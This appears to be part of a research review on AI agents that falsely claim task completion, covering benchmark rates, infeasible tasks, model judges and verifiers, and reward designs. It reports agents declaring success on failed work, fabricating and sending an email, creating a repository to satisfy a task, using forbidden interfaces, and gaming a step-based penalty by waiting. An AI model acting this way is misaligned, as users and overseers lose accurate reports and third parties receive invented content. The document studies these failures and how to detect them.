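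*RUIBench* (2026), another robot benchmark, found that 87.5% of failed attempts ended in a claim of completion. Telling the agent when an action had failed lowered this to 81.2%, and automatic retries lowered it to 75.0% without making the agent more successful. A fresh model shown only the last camera images the agent had received recognised 70.2% of the false claims by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and 80.9% of those by OpenAI's, Codex. The agents had therefore often received visible evidence of failure before they declared success.

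*AutoBuddy* (2026) reports a much lower rate, but it counts only tasks that agents reported done without making any gradable change. The rates from OSWorld and BreakingWeb also include work that agents did badly. In *AutoBuddy*, agents attempted 4,943 tasks in a simulated workplace, and 5.3% ended in such a claim. In another 25.2%, the agent acted on the wrong record, audience or channel, or produced wrong or incomplete content. Many of those attempts may also have ended with a report of success.

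### The rates side by side

The table shows the overall failure rate alongside the three measures of false claims. The rates for changed websites count every completion action as a claim and include attempts in which the agent altered data it should have left alone. For the file reviews, a failure means missing at least one file, and the last column is a minimum because agents may have completed some reviews without claiming to have done so.

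| Agent and task | Failure rate | False claims, share of attempts | False claims, share of failures | False claims, share of declared completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3.7-plus agent, OSWorld (Kumar and colleagues) | 20% | 18% | 90% | 19% |
| One VLAA-GUI configuration, OSWorld (Han and colleagues) | 27% | 25% | 92% | 27% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld (Kumar and colleagues) | 68% | at most 39% | at most 58% | 55% |
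| Six text-reading agents, changed websites (BreakingWeb) | 67% | 55% | 82% | about 63% |
| Three screenshot-only agents, changed websites (BreakingWeb) | 89% | 33% | 37% | about 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, file reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | 75% | 48% | 64% | at least 66% |
| Claude Opus 5, file reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | 61% | 36% | 59% | at least 48% |

The agents' ranking depends on the measure. The screenshot-only agents falsely claimed completion in the lowest share of their failures, 37%, but had the highest share of declared completions that were false. The two strongest desktop agents show the reverse. For someone choosing an agent, the most useful measures are probably the share of all attempts that end in a false claim and the share of declared completions that are false.

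Most of the variation in those two measures comes from how often the agents fail. If an agent declared every attempt finished, the share of its declared completions that were false would equal its failure rate. The two strongest desktop agents come very close to this, with false shares of 19% and 27% against failure rates of 20% and 27%. They made fewer false reports than the weaker agents because they completed more tasks, not because they were better at recognising their failures.

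A declared completion is somewhat more informative for UI-TARS and the screenshot-only agents, because the task is unfinished 12 or 13 percentage points less often after a declaration than across all attempts. But this could be because agents that get stuck never declare the task complete. A fairer test of whether an agent recognises its own failures would include only attempts that it chose to end.

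## What agents do when the task cannot be done

An agent that finds a task impossible should report it, but many agents keep trying, make up whatever is missing or do something else. Reinforcement learning may make this worse. In the ZeroGUI experiments, one agent improved on feasible tasks, but its success rate on infeasible ones fell from about 90% to about 70%, even though its training included some infeasible tasks.

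### How OSWorld scores an infeasible task

OSWorld's 30 infeasible tasks test whether an agent notices that a feature no longer exists or never did. For example, a user might ask for a setting that a video player's developers removed several versions ago. The agent should look for the setting and choose FAIL when it can't find it.

An agent asked to change a setting that does not exist can mislead the user by opening the preferences, changing nothing and declaring success, or by changing the setting with the most similar name and presenting that as what the user wanted. The second is probably harder to notice, because something on the computer did change. Both responses score 0 on OSWorld.

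The score doesn't depend on what the agent tells the user. An agent that explains that the setting is gone, switches on the closest alternative and ends with DONE gets 0, although it told the truth. An agent that chooses FAIL immediately gets full credit. Choosing FAIL on every task would score 8.1% on the whole benchmark, more than the 5.0% that Yang and colleagues list for GPT-4o in their ZeroGUI paper.

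### What happened to this ability in training

Yang and colleagues trained their agents in two stages. The first used feasible and infeasible tasks generated by GPT-4o. The second used the test tasks themselves, with rewards from the model judge instead of OSWorld's scripts.

The paper gives success rates for all tasks (S) and for the feasible ones alone (F). If w is the share of tasks that are infeasible, the success rate on those tasks is

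I = (S − (1 − w)F) / w

With w = 30/369, this gives the last column of the table. Aguvis-7B is a second, weaker GUI agent.

| Agent | All tasks | Feasible tasks | Infeasible tasks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO, before training | 17.7% | 11.3% | 90% |
| After generated tasks only | 18.2% | 14.7% | 58% |
| After test tasks only | 18.2% | 14.4% | 61% |
| After both stages | 20.2% | 15.8% | 70% |
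| Aguvis-7B, before training | 3.0% | 2.4% | 10% |
| After both stages | 4.9% | 4.5% | 9% |

UI-TARS passed about 15 more feasible tasks and about six fewer infeasible ones, so its overall score rose by only nine tasks. Someone who saw only the overall score would have missed the decline on infeasible tasks.

The calculated figures are rough. Because infeasible tasks make up only 8% of the benchmark, an error of half a point in the overall score shifts the score for infeasible tasks by about six points. Each score is the average of four runs that varied by about a point, so the 20-point fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

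A lenient judge can make an agent overconfident. Yang and colleagues also suggest that the judge may not know the software well enough to tell which features exist. Under its published prompt, the judge checks whether the last screenshot shows a completed task, and the prompt doesn't mention infeasible tasks. If the same prompt was used to score the infeasible test tasks in the second stage, a correct FAIL would have received no reward. But the success rate on infeasible tasks was higher after both stages than after the first alone, so this can't be the full explanation.

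The agent may also have been worse at recognising infeasible tasks than its original 90% suggests. Before training, it failed 89% of the feasible tasks. If many of those attempts also ended in FAIL, the agent was choosing FAIL whenever it got stuck, which is the correct answer on an infeasible task. The 90% would also be inflated if the test software recorded FAIL by default when the agent ran out of steps. In either case, training the agent to keep going and finish would lower its success on infeasible tasks without making it any worse at recognising them. The success rates don't show how often the agent wrongly chose FAIL, so they aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

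A smaller experiment tested whether the generated infeasible tasks helped. Yang and colleagues trained one agent with them and one without, and tested both on Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC:

| Generated training tasks | Success, feasible tasks | Success, infeasible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With infeasible tasks | 25.4% | 41.3% |
| Without infeasible tasks | 24.2% | 22.1% |

Success on infeasible tasks was almost twice as high with them, and success on feasible tasks was no lower. However, the published averages imply that only about 11% of the test tasks for these three programs are infeasible. That is probably fewer than ten tasks, so the 19-point difference amounts to about two tasks. I think this suggests that such training helps, but it isn't a good estimate of how much.

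### Training without any infeasible tasks

In *OS-Helix*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that can both operate the screen and run code. Their best agent, with 27 billion parameters, completed 66.44% of 361 OSWorld tasks. None of its training tasks were infeasible, because the software that generated them started from goals an agent could reach.

Two of the checks on new tasks would also have removed infeasible ones. A reviewing model checked that the goal was reachable, and the scoring script had to give the untouched computer a score of 0. Infeasible tasks would often fail the second check because the untouched computer is often their correct end state. The imitation stage used only successful attempts, so the agent probably saw few or no examples of correctly giving up.

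When the researchers removed the infeasible tasks from OSWorld and from WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows, average success rose by "up to 3–5 absolute points". They don't say which of their models this describes. If it applies to the best one on OSWorld, a rise of d points implies a success rate on infeasible tasks of

I = S − d(1 − w)/w

The result depends heavily on how many tasks are infeasible. Yang, Jin and colleagues put the share at roughly 10%, while Kumar and colleagues counted 27 of the same 361 tasks, or 7.5%.

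| Share of tasks that are infeasible | If success rises by 3 points | If success rises by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 29% | 5% |
| 10% | 39% | 21% |

On feasible tasks, the same agent would succeed 69% to 71% of the time. It therefore seems to have been much worse at infeasible tasks than at feasible ones, though "up to" means the gap could be smaller. Even an agent that failed all 27 infeasible tasks would gain only 5.4 points if they were removed.

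Most of these failures may not have been false claims, because the agent reportedly often continued until it ran out of steps. ZeroGUI's results are similarly ambiguous, since a failed infeasible task could mean a false DONE or an attempt that never ended. A low score on infeasible tasks shows that an agent doesn't report the problem, but not what it does instead.

Some of the failures may not have been mistakes. A task can be impossible through the menus but possible with a few lines of code, and the correct answer in OSWorld is still FAIL. Similarly, models used extensions to solve the VS Code background task. Agents with more ways to act will be able to complete more of the tasks labeled infeasible, so the labels will become less accurate as agents improve.

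The *OS-Helix* result also can't show whether reinforcement learning made the agent worse at recognising infeasible tasks. That would require the same calculation for the model before reinforcement learning.

### Giving up on tasks that can be done

An agent can also choose FAIL on a feasible task. This is a false report too, and it may harm the user more than a failed attempt would, because a user who is told that a task is impossible may not try it again.

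Feasible tasks far outnumber infeasible ones, so FAIL can be unreliable even if an agent rarely chooses it on a feasible task. Suppose an agent attempts 334 feasible tasks and 27 infeasible ones. It correctly chooses FAIL on 24 of the infeasible tasks (89%) and wrongly chooses it on about 33 of the feasible ones (10%). Of the 57 tasks it declares impossible, about 58% are feasible.

The overall success rate can hide how often an agent gives up on feasible tasks. A wrong FAIL lowers the score only if the agent would otherwise have completed the task, so a weak agent can give up on hundreds of feasible tasks with almost no effect on its score. Its score may even rise, as the agent that always chooses FAIL shows. Papers should therefore report how often an agent chooses FAIL on infeasible tasks and how often it does so on feasible ones. The first rate alone can be misleading, as with the UiPath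 agent in WindowsWorld, which did well only on impossible tasks.

An agent can catch most infeasible tasks without refusing feasible ones. The feasibility check in Kumar and colleagues' agent caught 20 of the 27 infeasible tasks and, as their totals imply, refused none of the 334 feasible ones. The executor never chose FAIL on the seven infeasible tasks that the check missed. The model could evidently recognise many impossible tasks when it only had to check feasibility, but it is less clear whether it could have done so while operating a program.

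### Continuing when a tool is missing

More systematic evidence comes from agents that don't use a screen. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested agents that work by calling software tools from a fixed list, for instance one tool that looks up an order and another that makes a payment. Their method, FeasiGen, turns feasible tasks into infeasible ones automatically:

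1. Three strong models attempt each task with all the tools available.
2. The software keeps the tasks that all three complete and finds the tools that every one of them used.
3. It removes those tools from the list.

The method produced 1,036 infeasible tasks from 2,327 original ones. It can wrongly label a task infeasible if there is a way to do it that none of the three models used. People checked 283 of the new tasks and confirmed that over 94% were infeasible.

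The researchers told each model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting and to answer STOP if it lacked a necessary tool. The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which the model carried on anyway. Across nine models, it ranged from 23.5% to 73.9%:

| Model | Success on original tasks | False continue rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
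| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

The models that completed the most tasks were not the best at recognising impossible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate but carried on with more than half of the impossible tasks. Models carried on most often in τ-bench, a set of longer customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, where one model did so 99.1% of the time.

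Mislabelled tasks are too rare to explain these rates. But an agent that carries on may still admit later that it couldn't finish, rather than claim success. Cheng and colleagues also found that some models gave correct answers without the tools they should have needed, and suspect that those models had already learned the test data.

Splitting the agent into a planner and an executor reduced the average false continue rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. The study's main measures don't include how often agents wrongly stop on feasible tasks, so part of the improvement could come from agents stopping more often in general.

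These agents had an easier job than GUI agents in one respect, because they could read the full list of tools at the start instead of searching through menus. I expect GUI agents to have more trouble recognising infeasible tasks, but this test can't confirm that.

### Making up what is missing

Anthropic's tests also show what agents do instead of reporting that a task cannot be done. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic modified screen-based tasks so that the intended solution no longer worked and added an obvious way to cheat, such as login details that would get the agent past a password page.

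Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to use the planted shortcuts. However, it was more likely than earlier models to find workarounds of its own without asking the user, which Anthropic calls "over-eagerness". The card gives three examples:

- The task was to forward an email that was not in the inbox. The model sometimes wrote the email itself, using invented information, and sent it.
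- The task was to tag an issue in a software repository that did not exist. The model created the repository and an issue, and then tagged it.
- The controls on a web page were broken. The model frequently ran JavaScript or used an exposed programming interface, although its instructions allowed only the graphical interface.

In the first case, the recipient gets a made-up message that looks genuine, and an honest report to the user afterwards won't undo that. In the second, the user gets a tagged issue, but not the one they meant. In the third, the user may get the right result, so a claim of completion could be true even though the agent broke a rule.

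The rate of over-eager behaviour therefore differs from the rate of false claims. It includes workarounds that the agent may have openly described to the user, and it could leave out some false claims. For example, if an agent can't find the email it was asked to forward, does nothing and reports that it forwarded it, the report is false but the agent has taken no action outside the task.

Anthropic repeated the screen-based test with instructions that encouraged or discouraged such workarounds. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.6 kept using them even when the instructions discouraged it. On impossible coding tasks in the same card, however, asking the model to report unreasonable problems instead of cheating lowered its cheating rate from 50% to 23%.

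For a later and more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an updated version of the screen-based test. The system card states the correct response explicitly, which is to go back to the user, explain the problem and ask what to do. Mythos Preview was less likely than Opus 4.6 to use workarounds by default, and it responded better to instructions. The card shows the rates in a chart, which *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, reads as follows:

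| Model | Neutral instructions | Discouraging instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Opus 4.6 used more workarounds when the instructions discouraged them, but this surprising increase could easily be chance. With 80 attempts per condition, for example, the difference between its two rates would have a standard error of about 7 points, nearly as large as the difference itself. The 28-point gap between the two models under discouraging instructions would also be about five times its standard error, so the improvement from one model to the other is probably real.

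The cards don't establish what caused the improvement, but they show that models sometimes make things up during reinforcement learning. Anthropic used other models to review several hundred thousand training transcripts for each of the two models. In a few of those from Mythos Preview, the model invented missing input data and carried on as if the user had supplied it. Opus 4.6 also hallucinated during training, especially when a simulated user seemed to expect it to have seen something that was missing. Anthropic doesn't say whether these attempts earned a reward, so it's unclear whether training encouraged the behavior.

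## How false completion claims are detected

The log of an attempt contains the agent's completion action and final message, so a claim of success is usually easy to identify but much harder to verify. If a task has no rule-based checker, a person or a model has to review the recording or inspect the computer, and people and models both make mistakes.

### One audit, from instruction to verdict

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes one attempt at a task in which the user wanted the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the filters on a car website, sorted the results by price and picked a car. The Universal Verifier, a model judge built by Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, had to determine whether the agent had picked the right one.

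An auditor starts with the instruction and lists what must be true at the end. Judging by the filters, the list for this task would be:

1. The car is a certified pre-owned 911.
2. It is from 2019 or later.
3. It is within 200 miles.
4. No cheaper listing meets the same conditions.
5. The final message tells the user which car it is.

The auditor should write this list of criteria before looking at the attempt. When the Microsoft researchers used a single model call to write and score the criteria, it tended to write ones that the agent had already met. The list should also include only what the user asked for. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An early version of the verifier also required ticket information and web links, which the user hadn't requested. The agent got 5 of 9 points and failed, but with a corrected list it got 5 of 6 and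 passed.

The next step is to find the evidence for each condition. The screenshot of the filters is the evidence for the first three, as long as the chosen car is among the filtered results. The list of results is the evidence for the fourth, and the final message is the evidence for the fifth.

The auditor then compares this evidence with the agent's claim. In one attempt, the agent set every filter correctly but presented the wrong car as the answer. The filtered results showed a cheaper one. A human annotator was at first inclined to accept the attempt because the method looked sound, and noticed the cheaper car only after reading the verifier's reasoning.

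Missing evidence needs more care. The Universal Verifier treats a price as invented if it appears in no screenshot. An agent also fails if it names the best ice hockey team in a conference after checking only one of the conference's two divisions. But an agent that looks through a whole website without finding a booking form may reasonably report that there is none. People also find these distinctions hard. The same annotator initially accepted a list of services at a UPS pickup point because they sounded like normal UPS services, although no screenshot showed them.

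### What each kind of evidence leaves out

The Porsche attempt was relatively easy to audit because the decisive fact appeared on the screen. A judge that sees only the end of an attempt can miss such a fact if it appeared earlier. *OSReward* tested eight judges on recorded OSWorld attempts, showing them the last five screenshots and the agent's text. Once attempts exceeded 16 steps, the judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed attempts they accepted as successful rose from 20% to 37%. The researchers attribute this to the last few screenshots not being enough to confirm a long task, though long tasks may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

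The full recording contains everything the agent saw, but it omits anything the screen didn't display. It may show a file's name but not its contents, and two identical screenshots can come from computers in different states. It also contains the agent's own commentary, which may be wrong.

A verifier with access to the live machine can check a completion claim directly, such as by opening the file the agent says it saved. But it has to do so before anyone resets the machine, so this doesn't work for old recordings. Inspection can also change the state it is checking, for example by closing a dialog box or losing an unsaved edit. And it doesn't show how the agent reached the final state, so it wouldn't reveal that the agent had guessed an answer instead of looking it up. The annotators for *OSReward* failed such guesses even when they were correct.

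Stored data is often the most exact evidence. If a shop's database contains no order, then none was placed, even if a confirmation page appeared. However, a script checks only the records its author thought of, and its expected answer can go out of date. Wan and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for the name of a company's chief executive, where the expected answer becomes wrong when the company appoints someone new. The database also doesn't record what the agent told the user, so a false answer to a question may leave no trace there.

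### Why model judges believe the agent

Some of the most detailed evidence on false completion claims comes from agents that call software tools instead of using a screen. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 recorded conversations from tau2-bench, in which such agents handle requests for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The final state of a database determines whether each attempt succeeded. Of the 1,730 failures, 36% ended in a false claim of success, 44% in an honest report, and the rest were ambiguous.

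The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. False claims occurred in 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. Such checks may discourage false claims, but one domain with 15 false claims isn't enough to separate their effect from other differences.

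Advani compared judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a judge gives each attempt a suspicion score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike precision, AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

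Five judge models, each tested with five kinds of prompt, scored between 0.46 and 0.64. The highest score came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Sonnet scored 0.63 when given the official task specification, which the agents never saw. All five judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

The judges put too much weight on confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated attempts in which the agent used words such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than attempts in which it admitted failure. Part of this difference is reasonable, because an agent that admits failure usually has failed. But the judges also consistently found honest failures more suspicious than failures that the agent falsely claimed were successes.

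However, closing language can't be the whole explanation. Removing the closing message raised AUROC for four of the five judges, but by less than 0.08, and lowered it for the fifth. Even without the message, the judges weren't much better than guessing.

A much simpler program did better. It counts words and word pairs, gives more weight to those that appear in few conversations, and learns from labelled examples which ones go with false claims. On tasks absent from its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. It takes about a millisecond per attempt, compared with about four seconds for a judge. But it partly learns the vocabulary of one business. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on shop conversations, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised a similar classifier's AUROC to between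 0.79 and 0.83.

Advani also considers a company that can review only 10% of its agents' conversations. The word-counting program would find 72% of the false claims, while the best judge would find 13%, but half of the program's warnings would be false alarms.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the two figures seem to come from different mixes of attempts. The share of false claims in a test set equals the share of attempts flagged, times precision, divided by recall. With the published precisions of 50% for the program and 58% for the judge, that share is about 7% in the program's test set and 45% in the judge's. If 45% of attempts contain false claims, a judge that flags one attempt in ten can find at most 22% of them, even if every flag is correct. The difference in AUROC doesn't have this problem, and the program also scored 0.83 on the judges' test set.

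In AppWorld, a set of tasks involving email, payments and other personal apps, coding agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they stop. A classifier that reads the sequence of software calls instead of words reached an AUROC of 0.95 on this data, while the best judge reached 0.54. All 1,879 attempts were failures, so these scores seem to measure how well each system separates false claims of success from honest reports of failure. A monitor could do that by reading the agent's status, but it needs to separate false claims from true ones.

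The judges' low score on AppWorld is also hard to interpret, because Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task and the correct answer was always no. A perfect judge would have given every attempt the same score and so had an AUROC of 0.5. The tau2-bench results are therefore much better evidence that judges miss false claims.

### The agent's text against the screen

*OSReward* found a similar weakness in judges of GUI agents. It tested 27 models on 1,019 human-labeled attempts from websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Each judge received the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions from the whole attempt.

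Removing all of this text changed 22.7% of the judge's verdicts. Varying which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5% to 7%, about as many as rerunning the same judge with some randomness. In the case where an agent claimed to have run "git status", the judge gave more weight to the agent's narration than to the terminal, which showed no such command. In another case, an agent recommended a documentary as recently popular although the screen gave its date as 2017.

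Hiding the agent's text from the judge lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and by much more on websites, because the text records what the agent typed and the last few screenshots may not. Removing only the reasoning and keeping the actions lowered it by 1.8 points. ZeroGUI's judge, however, was more precise without the agent's messages. A judge might therefore do best with a list of the agent's actions but not its claims about what they achieved.

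Giving the judge more screenshots can also make it less reliable. Wan and colleagues took 123 attempts in which a single screenshot was enough to decide whether the task was complete. They always showed the judge that screenshot, and added increasing numbers of others from the same attempt. As screenshots were added, the judge's precision fell from 56% to 45%, so by the end more than half of the attempts it accepted were failures. Its recall rose slightly, which means it became more lenient.

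To test whether the longer input had lowered the judge's overall score, the researchers replaced the added screenshots with meaningless images that took up the same amount of input. These images did not lower the score, so the problem was apparently the competing content in the screenshots. The experiment used only one judge, built on a fairly small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and a stronger judge might be less easily distracted.

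### What an accurate judge costs

The table shows how often some of the judges in *OSReward* accepted a failure or rejected a success. The hard set has 284 attempts, mostly ones the human annotators had disagreed on. Costs are list prices for judging all 1,019 attempts.

| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Failures accepted, hard set | Successes rejected, hard set | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
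| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 9% | 30% | 30% | $86–100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 8% | 32% | 34% | $45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | 3% | 56% | 14% | $2.02 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14% | 13% | 42% | 34% | $1.36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 1% | 86% | 2% | $1.36 |

The researchers made their own judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, by training Qwen3.5-9B on about 100,000 examples of judgements. Strong judges supplied the labels, and the researchers kept only attempts on which nearly all the judges agreed. A second stage of training focused on failed attempts that looked successful. The trained judge accepts far fewer failures than the original model and costs the same to run, but it also rejects many more successes.

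A majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the three tended to fail on the same attempts.

Kumar and colleagues tested a qwen3.7-plus agent that declared 331 tasks finished, 64 of them falsely. If Opus 4.8 checked these claims with the same error rates as on the full set, it would catch about 57 of the false ones and wrongly flag about 24 of the 267 true ones. With its error rates on the hard set, it would catch about 45 and wrongly flag about 81, so most of its warnings would be false alarms. A capable agent's false claims may more closely resemble those in the hard set, since such an agent probably leaves fewer obvious failures.

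### The Universal Verifier

The Universal Verifier tries to avoid being distracted by the agent's text or by irrelevant screenshots. It first writes a rubric, a list of scored criteria, from the instruction alone. It then rates each screenshot's relevance to each criterion and examines only the most relevant ones. One task was to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. Of the 14 screenshots, the tenth was the most relevant to the magazines' recommendation and the last was the most relevant to the purchase. A judge that looked only at the final screen would have seen the purchase page but not which product the magazine recommended.

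The verifier scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and actions and then with the screenshots. If the scores differ, the agent may have made a claim that does not match the screen. In one attempt, the agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the figure in the abstract it had opened was 2.8%. A separate pass checks for unwanted side effects. One agent, asked only to compare shipping options for a car part, also added the part to the shopping cart.

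The verifier then scores process and outcome separately. A false claim can lower both scores, whereas a login wall that the agent honestly reports lowers only the outcome score.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* compares the outcome score with human labels and with two earlier judges. The researchers labelled 140 attempts themselves, and annotators managed by Browserbase labelled another 106:

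| Judge | Failures accepted (140 attempts) | Successes rejected (140 attempts) | Failures accepted (106 attempts) | Successes rejected (106 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

A better underlying model accounts for some of the improvement. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's judge accepted 10% of failures in the first set and 28% in the second. The researchers tuned the Universal Verifier on the first set, so the second set is a fairer test.

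A verifier that accepts only 8% of failed attempts can still leave many false claims undetected if the agent rarely succeeds. The published figures imply that only about 18 of the 106 attempts succeeded. The verifier accepted about 12 of those and about seven of the 88 failures, so more than a third of the attempts it accepted had failed.

On the second set, the verifier agrees with people (Cohen's kappa of 0.58) about as well as two people agree with each other (0.53 to 0.57). But the annotators had seen the verifier's verdict and reasoning before they gave these labels. When they judged the attempts without this information, kappa was only 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the attempts they had accepted. They may have changed their minds because the verifier had found real mistakes, as in the Porsche attempt, or because they trusted it too much. The verifier accepted about 5% of failures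 under both the blind and the informed labels, so its low false positive rate doesn't depend on the annotators having seen its verdict.

The Universal Verifier's main drawback is the number of model calls it needs. Checking one attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls, though many of them can run at the same time. The extra checking can change an agent's measured success rate. Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft, succeeded on 74.6% of the WebVoyager tasks according to that benchmark's own judge, but on only 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier.

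### Inspecting the machine after the attempt

*VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards* uses two models to check an agent's work and can collect evidence that no recording contains. (Another October 2026 system, also named VeriCUA, inspects the live machine too.) The first model, the judge, reads the agent's actions and latest screenshots, lists the conditions for success, and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If the result is still uncertain, the second model, the probe, operates the computer to look for the missing evidence. Its instructions forbid it to finish or repair the agent's work. The judge can use the probe at most twice.

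Detection depends heavily on the choice of what to inspect. In one example, the task required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, used as the judge without special training, had the probe compare all the slides, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained judge had the probe look for a slide without notes. The probe found one, which proved that the task had failed.

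The researchers trained the judge by reinforcement learning on OSWorld and tested it on new attempts from three benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the rule-based checkers. It includes ZeroGUI's judge and VAGEN, an earlier verifier by Cui and colleagues that also probes the live environment. All the judges except GPT-5.4 used the same 4-billion-parameter model.

| Verifier | Evidence | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
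|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI's judge | Screenshots | 71.5% | 73.0% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
| VAGEN | Live machine | 65.3% | 70.3% | 56.3% | 64.0% |
| VeriCUA's method, GPT-5.4 | Live machine | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| VeriCUA's method, untrained 4B judge | Live machine | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| VeriCUA, trained 4B judge | Live machine | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

Access to the machine was not enough by itself to make a judge accurate. VAGEN, which had this access, matched the checkers slightly less often than ZeroGUI's judge, which read only screenshots but had the small advantage of a vote over four runs. Training improved VeriCUA's judge by 8.3 points on OSWorld but by only 1.3 points on the web tasks, or about one of the 100 attempts tested. After training, it still disagreed with the checkers on more than a third of the web attempts.

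These percentages combine accepted failures with rejected successes, so they can't be compared directly with the Universal Verifier's false positive rate. The main overhead is also different, because the probe has to operate a computer after each uncertain attempt. The probe processed 48% to 60% less text and image data with the trained judge than with GPT-5.4 given a few worked examples, depending on the benchmark.

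### When people are the standard

Researchers usually measure a judge's errors against human labels, but people also disagree about whether an attempt succeeded. Three annotators for *OSReward* labelled each attempt independently and were unanimous on only 75%. Senior reviewers decided the rest, discarded some, and later found 18 wrong labels among the candidates for the hard set. Wan and colleagues also had an independent expert judge 278 difficult attempts from the same evidence a model would receive, and the expert's verdicts matched the final labels 80.9% of the time.

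AgentRewardBench is a widely used standard for testing judges, with expert labels for 1,302 attempts at web tasks. No model judge in the original study had a precision above 70%. The Microsoft researchers later had an expert recheck 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench had labelled successful, and the expert considered eight of them failures. In one, the agent was supposed to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot.

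The reported "false positive rate" of 27% is the share of labelled successes that were wrong, not the share of failures that the annotators accepted. With only 30 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 44%. One person did the recheck using the Universal Verifier's guidelines, so some of the eight labels judged wrong may reflect a stricter standard rather than clear mistakes.

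Still, the error is in the same direction as in the Browserbase annotations. When those annotators changed their outcome verdicts after reading the verifier's reasoning, 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. People seem to miss false completion claims for some of the same reasons as models, such as trusting an attempt that looks methodical. Dong and colleagues found the opposite error in rule-based checkers, but they examined only failure verdicts.

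Lenient labels can make a good judge look too strict. If 27% of the labelled successes are really failures, a judge that makes no mistakes will appear to wrongly reject 27% of successes. The Universal Verifier's rejection rate of 31% to 32% for labelled successes was measured on different attempts with different labels, but some of those rejections may also have been correct.

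## Training methods meant to reduce false completion claims

Six methods published between July 2025 and September 2026 try to make agents finish their work before they stop. Some change the reward, one has the agent provide proof, and others improve the checkers or the examples used in training. Task success rose with each method, but the main results don't measure how often agents falsely claim completion. Five of the six use reinforcement learning, and when the judge is accurate, all five treat a false DONE the same as an admission of failure at the same point.

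### Charging for an early failure

Shi and colleagues wanted to stop phone agents from giving up early. In their method, MobileGUI-RL, an attempt that fails after n steps, with a limit of N steps, gets the reward

−β(1 − n/N)

where β is the largest possible penalty. If β is 0.5 and the limit is 25 steps, a failure costs 0.4 at step 5, 0.1 at step 20 and nothing at step 25.

The penalty depends on when the agent stops, so an agent can avoid it by waiting. Suppose that at step 10 an agent has a 20% chance of having finished the task, and that the reward for success is 1. Declaring DONE immediately earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.3, or −0.04. If the agent does nothing until step 25 and then declares DONE, it earns an average of 0.20, although the claim is no more likely to be true. The agents in this study had a "wait" action, so they could have done this.

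MobileGUI-RL's bonus for speed makes waiting less attractive. With the 5% reduction per step from the earlier example, the doubtful agent earns −0.12 if it stops at step 10 and 0.06 if it waits. An agent that is 80% likely to have finished earns 0.43 by stopping and 0.23 by waiting. The combined reward therefore delays doubtful claims more than confident ones, but the agent is still rewarded for doubtful claims in the end. These claims become rarer only if the agent uses the extra steps to finish the task.

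In one encouraging example, an agent had to create a 30-minute calendar event with a title and a description. Before training, it left out the description and didn't set the end time. After training, it added the description and set the end time. But this is a single case that the researchers chose as an illustration.

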